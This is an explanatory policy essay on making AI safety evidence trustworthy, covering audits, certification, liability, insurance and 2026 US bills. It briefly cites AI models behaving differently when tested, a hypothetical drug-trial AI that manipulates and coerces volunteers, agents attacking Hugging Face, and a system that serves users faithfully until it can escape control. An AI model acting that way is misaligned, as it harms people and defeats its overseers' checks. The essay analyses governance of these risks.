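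Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Plants that disclosed what they paid for an audit reported an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them, and the industry had gone to court to end the audits, arguing that nobody acted on the reports.

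The study covered 473 plants around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
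- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise re-checks at some plants under the old system, to find out how honest ordinary audits were. The difference between the auditors' and the engineers' readings directly measures false reporting.

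| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors tended to choose figures just under the limit, presumably because these looked plausible and attracted little attention.

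Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that had neither chosen nor paid it, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new scheme. But auditors under the new system still put far more plants just below the particle limit than the engineers did, so some false reporting continued.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Plants had good reason to take accurate reports seriously because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of them in the year before the study, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings.

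This is the best available evidence on how to make commissioned audits honest, because it compares real firms randomly assigned to two systems. But it has limits. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would do little if a lenient auditor could still expect to attract more clients. Roughly three in ten plants filed no report in each year. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the day, much as an AI model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

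Re-checking should be easier for AI than for factory smoke, because another tester can put the same questions to the same version of a model the next day. Randomly assigning testers would be harder, because few organisations can test how well an advanced model hacks into a network, and they may disagree about how to do it. Gujarat had 42 audit firms taking standard measurements in the first year. A regulator could still use the price check immediately. If a developer paid $20,000 for a certificate that should have required millions of trials, the tester probably didn't run most of them.

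### The audits that Europe requires

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, but lets them choose the auditor. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the opinion is less than fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it will not.

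Most of the overall opinions in the first round, which companies published in late 2024, were negative, although the Gujarat results might lead one to expect favourable ones. This is partly because, under the Commission's detailed rules, failing a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. It may also be because platforms had little to gain from a favourable opinion. It does not protect them from a fine, and a negative one causes little embarrassment when most competitors have one too. A plant in Gujarat, by contrast, could lose its electricity because of a bad reading.

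The reports were less informative than the word "negative" suggests. Auditors judged compliance partly against benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Some declined to reach a conclusion about duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were the ones outsiders most wanted to know about. An auditor who checks that a company followed its risk-assessment procedure can also miss a risk that the procedure left out, as X's risk reports left out Grok.

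OpenAI will have to commission audits of this kind once its duties for ChatGPT's search function apply in January 2027. A model's failure rate is easier to measure than a platform's effect on elections, so these audits could be more precise than the earlier ones if the auditor can choose the questions.

### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

Several American proposals would give firms a stronger reason to commission evidence by offering protection from lawsuits in return. They build on "regulatory markets", an idea published in 2019 by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Under this approach, a government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of dangerous medical answers, and licenses private regulators. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the targets.

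Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a similar division of work. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government approves to certify AI developers against safety criteria. It argues that governments lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone, and that companies left to themselves will not consistently put the public first. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, these verifiers would certify only companies that volunteered.

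*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds a reward for developers that volunteer for certification by a private body. A certified developer would have a safe harbour from tort liability, the duty to pay damages for civil wrongs, when customers misuse its models. The private body would audit the developer about once a year. The safe harbour would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, nor would it apply if the developer's own model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

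Under Ball's plan, the man whose chatbot mistook his heart attack for indigestion could still sue the developer, because he had not misused anything. Someone harmed by a jailbreaker could usually sue only the jailbreaker. If the government found that a private body had ignored violations, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose protection. This gives developers some reason to avoid a careless certifier.

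California considered a broader shield in SB 813, a bill backed by Fathom. It would have protected developers from tort liability if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state's attorney general had accredited, but it failed in the 2026 session. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits without offering a shield. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials.

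Connecticut has gone furthest. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot programme, running from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant must name the risks it will check, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure whether certified models stay within those levels. A verifier must also reassess a model after a material change, such as a change to its training data or intended use.

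A developer sued over personal injury or property damage can show the court its certificate, but only if the case concerns a risk the certificate covers. The court may consider the certificate but need not accept that the developer was careful. The certificate has no force against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

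The benefit may be modest, since American courts often already let a firm show that it followed a recognised standard. The state must evaluate the programme by the end of 2028, 18 months after it begins. By then it can see how many firms have joined and how strict the verifiers are, but probably not whether certified models cause fewer rare injuries.

### What a firm would buy

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them under these schemes. Verifiers could also compete by being easier to satisfy, although competition between them is meant to improve standards.

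The seriousness of this problem depends on what protection the certificate gives the firm. The chatbot in the earlier example has a 20 per cent chance of containing a defect that would cause $30 million of harm. A reliable test costs $1 million, a weak test that finds the defect one time in ten costs $100,000, and a complete fix costs $8 million. Suppose that verifiers accept either test, the firm must fix whatever the test finds, and victims are fully compensated unless the certificate protects the firm.

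| Effect of the certificate | Firm's expected cost with the weak test | Firm's expected cost with the reliable test | Firm buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all liability | $0.26 million | $2.6 million | Weak test |
| Removes three-quarters of the damages | $1.61 million | $2.6 million | Weak test |
| Removes half of the damages | $2.96 million | $2.6 million | Reliable test |
| No effect on liability | $5.66 million | $2.6 million | Reliable test |

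A firm fully shielded from liability gains nothing by finding the defect, so it buys the cheapest certificate that the state accepts, as it would if the law merely required some test. If it remains liable, it wants to know about the defect before somebody gets hurt. It switches from the weak test to a better one when it expects to pay for about 43 per cent of the harm that the weak test misses.

Another advantage of Connecticut's rule, which the table omits, is that an injured person's lawyer can ask in court what the test involved, so a weak certificate should reduce damages less than a strong one. A full shield gives the same protection whether the certificate is weak or strong, and nobody needs to examine the test after the harm occurs.

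A liability shield could still work if someone other than the firm controlled the test. If the state assigned verifiers at random and re-checked their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the firm could not buy the weak certificate. It would then pay $2.6 million for the reliable test and the likely repairs, because going without a certificate would cost it $6 million in expected damages.

That depends on victims being able to win their claims, because a shield is worth no more to a firm than the liability it removes. If victims recovered only one time in ten, the firm would expect to pay just $600,000 without any test, so it would not spend $2.6 million to escape liability. It would not test voluntarily either, for the same reasons that firms avoid evidence when liability is weak. But it would pay $260,000 for the weak certificate if that brought a full shield, which would leave the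 victims with almost the same harm and no claim against the firm.

The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Unlike a certifier, which keeps its fee even if it passes a dangerous model, an insurer that misjudges the danger must pay claims from its own capital. Insurers would still need reliable tests because, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out, they cannot see whether a company's claimed safeguards exist.

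Supporters of certification can point out that a state can withdraw a verifier's approval, and that business customers may not trust a certificate from a body that passes everyone. These pressures are real but not always enough. Credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect before the 2008 financial crisis, and they still gave high ratings to securities that collapsed.

### How to pay a private regulator

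If the developer should not pay the verifier directly, the government has to decide what to pay for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares several options in a mathematical model of regulatory markets. In its main example, a private regulator can spend 1 extra unit of money on good methods, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company. A regulator that does not invest catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to cut corners.

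The most important case is when companies behave safely under a good regulator and unsafely under a bad one. If the government offers a payment of 1.2 units, each regulator's profit is as follows.

| What the government pays for | Profit if the regulator invests | Profit if it does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing a company, whatever happens | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
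| Overseeing a company, unless the regulator misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee rewards regulators for saving money on detection. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also discourages investment in detection. A regulator that detects well deters companies from taking risks, so it has nobody to catch and cannot recover its investment. Regulators therefore stop investing, which lets companies take risks again.

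Under what Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive, a regulator loses a fee if it misses unsafe behaviour. Investing in good detection is then the better choice as long as the fee exceeds the extra cost. The incentive rewards deterrence even in a year when nothing goes wrong. When the simulated regulators and companies learned by copying whoever did best, companies sometimes became safe out of habit. This allowed lazy regulators to keep their fees, and unsafe behaviour then returned. The scheme also slowed some companies whose risks were worth taking, though much less than direct regulation by a government with equally good methods did.

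The vigilant fee requires the government to find some of the failures that the private regulator missed, so the government cannot leave all the monitoring to the market. The re-checks in Gujarat served this purpose. Connecticut has a weaker version, in which officials may drop a verifier if a certified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a material flaw in the verifier's methods. But officials can use this power only after someone has been harmed and the harm has been traced to the model.

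The model supports re-checking verifiers more strongly than it supports the American bills. In the model, the government's payment motivates regulators to invest, whereas under the bills the money would typically come from developers, and Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators who judge them favourably. The model also has no liability shield, so it cannot show whether the fear of losing a licence would outweigh the profit from leniency.

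### A simulated market for tests

Keeping the questions secret is an obvious way to stop a firm from tuning its system to a test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a simulation with six developers, an organisation that publishes test scores, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules did in others. Each run lasted 40 simulated months.

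A simulation like this can show that a result follows from its assumptions and suggest what to look for in real data, but it cannot establish how common or large the effect is in real markets. The researchers chose, for example, what customers need and how much each skill counts in each test, and they state that their simulation does not predict any real market.

When all 13 tests became secret, the gap between each model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs the test most closely matched shrank for ten tests and grew for three, including one on clinical reasoning. The public clinical test mainly measured medical knowledge, but the simulated secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, in which the developers had invested heavily. Scores rose although the models served customers no better. The pattern disappeared when the secret and public versions gave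 each skill the same weight. A regulator who keeps test questions secret should therefore check that they still measure the skill patients depend on.

The simulation also included an organisation that earned money from the developers it tested. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and publish the best score, and to get early information about new tests. In the two runs where language models made the decisions, scores overstated customers' satisfaction slightly more than in matching runs without these payments, and developers spent a slightly smaller share of their budgets on safety. The market also became less concentrated in those runs, but it became more concentrated when fixed rules made the decisions. Two runs are far too few to establish even the direction of these effects.

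Meta used this practice before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, when it privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. As with the 14 audits, the best of many noisy results can look good even if none of the versions has improved. A reader who sees only the published score cannot tell how many others the developer left out.

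## Harms that exceed what a firm can pay

Even a firm with excellent evidence about its system may ignore a danger if the damage would cost more than the firm owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets releases a model that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion. The developer cannot lose more than its $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. A precaution that costs $500 million and removes the risk would leave society $500 million better off, but the developer would reject it because it would be $400 million worse off.

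Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they are too poor to be worth suing. A higher penalty does not help, because $100 billion in damages would already bankrupt the developer. The developer also gains nothing from making the disaster smaller if it would still owe more than it has. For example, a $10 million safeguard that cut the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would not reduce what the developer pays in damages.

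Negligence can work better than strict liability when a harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose an $80 million safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster, and that this reduction is worth $500 million to society. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer only $50 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as sufficient care, a developer that buys it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The safeguard then saves the developer the full $100 million, so the developer buys it. This counts against strict liability for the very worst harms, although it assumes that a court can tell which safeguard was the right one.

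### Harms that never reach a court

Some harms would escape liability even if the firm had unlimited money. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe could leave a country without working courts.

Other harms are spread so thinly that separate suits aren't worthwhile. A class action can combine the claims, but only if someone notices the loss and can show it had a common cause. Some harms give no individual a claim. Weil's examples are election interference and misinformation, though he doubts these risks are as large as many people fear.

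A company can also contribute to a harm in a way that no court would treat as a legal cause. Suppose a company publishes a powerful model that helps its rivals catch up, and a leading developer responds by carelessly rushing out a product that harms people. Weil thinks the victims could sue the developer but not the company that published the model.

Weil is more optimistic about tracing ordinary AI harms. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments to a group advising California, Weil and Arnold (2025) compare liability to a carbon price, since both make a company pay for damage it would otherwise ignore. They expect that people will usually be able to trace an AI harm to a particular system, whereas no one can trace a share of a heatwave to one company. Their expectation is plausible for an attack by AI agents that leaves server logs, but less so for bad advice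 in a private chat.

### Charging for near misses

Weil would make developers of frontier AI strictly liable, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. He thinks courts consider too little when they decide whether someone was negligent. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so large. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

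The distinction matters because the usual tests may be inadequate. In 2024, Anthropic told California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil replied that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer could follow every best practice and still release something very dangerous.

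Strict liability alone does not solve the $1 trillion disaster, so Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that could easily have gone much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case shows that its system deceives and coerces people in ways that nobody intended. The court would make the company pay for the injuries and for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe that it took by using such a system.

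Whether this works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. In the opening example, the developer already expects to lose $100 million from the catastrophe itself, so damages for near misses must make up the other $900 million.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Near misses to expect from this model | Extra damages needed for each | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $0.9 billion | Yes |
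| 100 | 0.1 | $9 billion | Yes |
| 10 | 0.01 | $90 billion | Barely |
| 2 | 0.002 | $450 billion | No |

In the first three rows, the developer's total expected cost rises to $1 billion, so the developer buys the $500 million precaution, assuming the precaution also prevents the near misses. Weil argues more generally that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, he thinks punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks, and governments may then need to approve models before release, much as they approve drugs.

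The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind. Hugging Face could measure its losses, but the same behaviour aimed at a hospital or a power grid might have done far more damage.

### Objections and replies

The awards could be enormous compared with the injuries. If the drug trial's victims suffered $2 million of harm and the court added $900 million, the ratio would be 450 to 1, far above the nine to one that American courts normally treat as the limit. Weil's approach has some precedent. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages over a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But that potential harm was mainly to the company that sued. Weil's damages would be for a risk to millions of people outside the case, and a jury may not punish a defendant directly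 for harm to such people. A legislature would probably have to impose the charge as a fine.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Suppose one expert thinks the incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a $1 trillion disaster, and another thinks it was 1 in 100,000. The jury would award $1 billion if it believed the first expert and $10 million if it believed the second, and at $10 million the developer would again reject the precaution. Weil accepts that courts will need better methods and says that technical safety researchers should make them a priority. That is a reasonable research agenda, but the proposal still depends on an estimate that nobody can yet make reliably.

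Critics also worry that such heavy liability would slow innovation. Weil answers that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, its developer and customers should be willing to pay for those risks, and that a product should be delayed if it can't earn enough to cover its expected harm. This is right only if the developer can collect most of the benefit. Otherwise, the developer may withhold a valuable model for the same reason that it over-blocks answers.

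A requirement to insure poses the greatest risk to smaller developers. Weil would base the required cover on the maximum harm that a system would likely cause, so a small company with a weak model would need little, but one with a dangerous model might find no insurer and have to stop. That seems harsh, but such a company is also the least able to pay its victims. Developers could move abroad instead. Weil notes that they would still be liable for injuries in countries with strict laws, though collecting the money would be difficult if they had no assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Ofcom's trouble collecting fines from small overseas websites suggests that such treaties would matter a good deal.

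A more basic difficulty is that the most dangerous systems may produce the fewest near misses. Weil himself describes a system that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape their control. Courts would have nothing to punish until it was too late to prevent the harm.

Charging for near misses could also discourage firms from revealing them. If an admission like Anthropic's about the false homicide tip might cost a developer $900 million, its lawyers would advise it to stay silent, and perhaps to monitor less. Kaplow and Shavell's lower penalty for self-reported harm would reduce this danger.

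### What an insurer could add

The last part of Weil's proposal is compulsory insurance, which can make a firm behave as if it owned more than it does. For example, a start-up might have $50 million of assets and an AI product with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A $4 million precaution would reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent. The insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay.

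| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Start-up's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.5 million | $4.05 million | Declines |
| Compulsory cover of $1 billion, insurer can check the precaution | $10 million | $5 million | Buys |
| The same cover, insurer cannot check | $10 million | $14 million | Declines |
| Insurer can check, but victims recover only one time in ten | $1 million | $4.1 million | Declines |

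The start-up would never buy the insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $10 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Shavell made this point in 1986, and it is the main argument for compulsory insurance. But compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can find out how careful the firm is. Otherwise the firm pays the same premium whatever it does, and loses even the small incentive to take care that came from having its own $50 million at risk. For this reason, insurers usually make customers bear part of each loss.

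An insurer that can check therefore has a strong interest in good safety evidence. The precaution is worth $5 million a year more than it costs, so the firm and its insurer could profitably spend up to that amount proving that it exists and works. An earlier example is a company in Hartford, Connecticut, which began insuring steam boilers in 1866 and sent engineers to inspect them. Boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn which faults mattered. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so insurers would have to rely on tests of models, despite the weaknesses of such tests.

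Insurers' capacity is also limited. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025 to cover all the risks they accept, from hurricanes to plane crashes. They could not promise $1 trillion to the victims of a single developer. The American nuclear industry has a smaller version of this problem. Each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private cover, all the owners share the cost of a larger accident, and the law caps the total at roughly $16 billion. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because it would protect developers from the losses they most need to consider. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

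### What insurers have done so far

Many insurers have moved away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies starting in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them.

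An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could pay $400 million to one company whose AI agent went wrong, but could not cover 10,000 losses caused at once by a fault in one model. Insurers normally rely on their customers' accidents being independent, but thousands of businesses that use the same model can have the same accident on the same day.

Developers themselves appear to have little insurance. The *Financial Times* had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought it had much less. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03 per cent of the harm in the opening example.

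Some insurers have instead begun to cover AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, offers businesses up to $50 million of cover for AI agents and requires the agents to be tested against its own safety standard. That is enough for losses such as those from a customer service agent that wrongly issues refunds, but it would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe.

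An exclusion could also be useful, because a business that loses its cover for AI may ask its supplier for evidence or for a promise to pay. But if the business carries on uninsured, its customers are worse off.

Weil and Arnold, whose comments LawAI published without endorsing them, argue that insurance will probably achieve little without liability. A company that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. Requiring the company to buy insurance does not solve this, because the premium reflects only the claims that victims can win. In the last row of the table, nine-tenths of the harm never leads to a payment, so the premium falls to $1 million and the start-up again declines the precaution. Weil and Arnold list several ways that harm could go uncompensated, including gaps in existing law, weak enforcement, new safe harbours and a federal law that overrides state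 liability.

### When a rule and liability work better together

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to combine advance rules with liability. It shows that the two, which economists had tended to treat as substitutes, can be complements under negligence when firms are uncertain how much care a court will require, as AI firms are.

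In an invented example, a developer with ample assets chooses how much to spend on care. It knows only the chance that a court would call each level of spending careless. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Chance that a court finds the firm careless | Firm's expected cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25% | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 80 | 25% | 30 | 90 |
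| 20 | 30 | 20% | 26 | 50 |
| 30 | 25 | 10% | 32.5 | 55 |

The developer should spend $20 million on care, but under liability alone it spends nothing and hopes that the court is lenient. Suppose a regulator then requires it to spend at least $10 million. The developer can no longer spend nothing, and its next cheapest option is to spend $20 million. The regulator did not have to know the right amount. Without liability, the same rule would have led the developer to spend only $10 million.

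Kolstad and colleagues conclude, as Shavell did, that an advance rule should demand less when it works alongside liability than when it works alone. A minimum requirement does not help if uncertainty about the liability standard makes firms too careful, which can happen when they know roughly what the standard is and want to stay safely above it. In that case, clarifying the standard would do more good than setting a minimum.

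When harms could far exceed a firm's assets, regulators have to rely more on the rule and less on liability. The threat of a lawsuit can push a developer to take more care than a modest minimum requires if it could pay the damages, but adds very little if it would be bankrupt long before it had paid for a tenth of the harm. In that case, a regulator who sets a low minimum, hoping that liability will supply the rest, will probably be disappointed.

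### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would apply an open standard before any harm occurred. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks.

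The commerce secretary could also ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Reuters, which published both articles, could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

These powers suit cases where a firm could not pay for the harm, because they apply before the harm happens. They would also make it harder for developers to avoid gathering evidence, since one that had never tested for a danger would have little to show the secretary. Auditors could check whatever it did show, as the engineers in Gujarat re-checked pollution readings. Much would depend on the bill's wording, however. Reuters's headline described a duty to mitigate "known" major risks. If the bill itself had that limit, a developer could reduce its duties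 by learning less about the risks.

The government needs a good estimate of the risk to use its power to block a model well. Suppose the model in the opening example would bring society $20 billion of benefits. Its expected harm is $1 billion, so blocking it permanently would be a serious mistake. The government should instead allow it on condition that the developer pays for the $500 million precaution. A judge reviewing the decision would need evidence about a 0.1 per cent risk, and most of that evidence would come from the developer.

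### Overriding state law

The Senate draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as their use to design nuclear or biological weapons. Developers want one national standard instead of fifty state ones. Earlier attempts to override state laws were broader. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Senator Markey's office. In June 2026 two members of the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

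A federal override might remove only statutes such as California's SB 53, or also the ordinary state law under which injured people sue. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on similar questions. In 2008 it held that a patient could not sue over a catheter that burst during surgery, because federal officials had approved the device and the federal law on medical devices barred states from adding their own "requirements". The federal law on drugs had no similar clause, and a year later the Court allowed a musician who had lost an arm after an injection to sue the drug's maker, although federal officials had approved the label.

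If an AI statute followed the example of medical device law, a developer that satisfied the commerce secretary might owe nothing to the victims of a disaster. Its insurer would have nothing to insure, and the developer would have less reason to take any precaution the secretary had not thought of. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that the law does not affect claims for injury.

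### After the midterms

The negotiators did not reach agreement before the election. Cruz had cancelled a committee vote planned before the August recess. In mid-September nobody had published a text, and the main dispute was over who should run the tests (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). As of early December, the draft is still not law.

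Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan to require independent testing of advanced systems and to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Trahan intends to pursue both. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has also promised mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers.

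Senator Maria Cantwell, who may return to chair the Commerce Committee, published the most detailed plan in October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who said the means of enforcement would have to be worked out in later discussions. The choice of enforcement method matters for the largest risks, because a fine after a catastrophe, like damages, is limited by what the firm can pay, while a power to delay a release does not depend on the firm's assets.

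Combining testing with liability would be close to what Kolstad and colleagues recommend, but passing such a law will be difficult. In September President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. According to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least 11 Republicans to override a veto and four to end a filibuster. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as one that funds the government. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

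In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of their AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. From January the same lawmakers, as committee chairs, will be able to compel executives to testify without needing the president's support. That testimony could reveal evidence of near misses that no victim has discovered.
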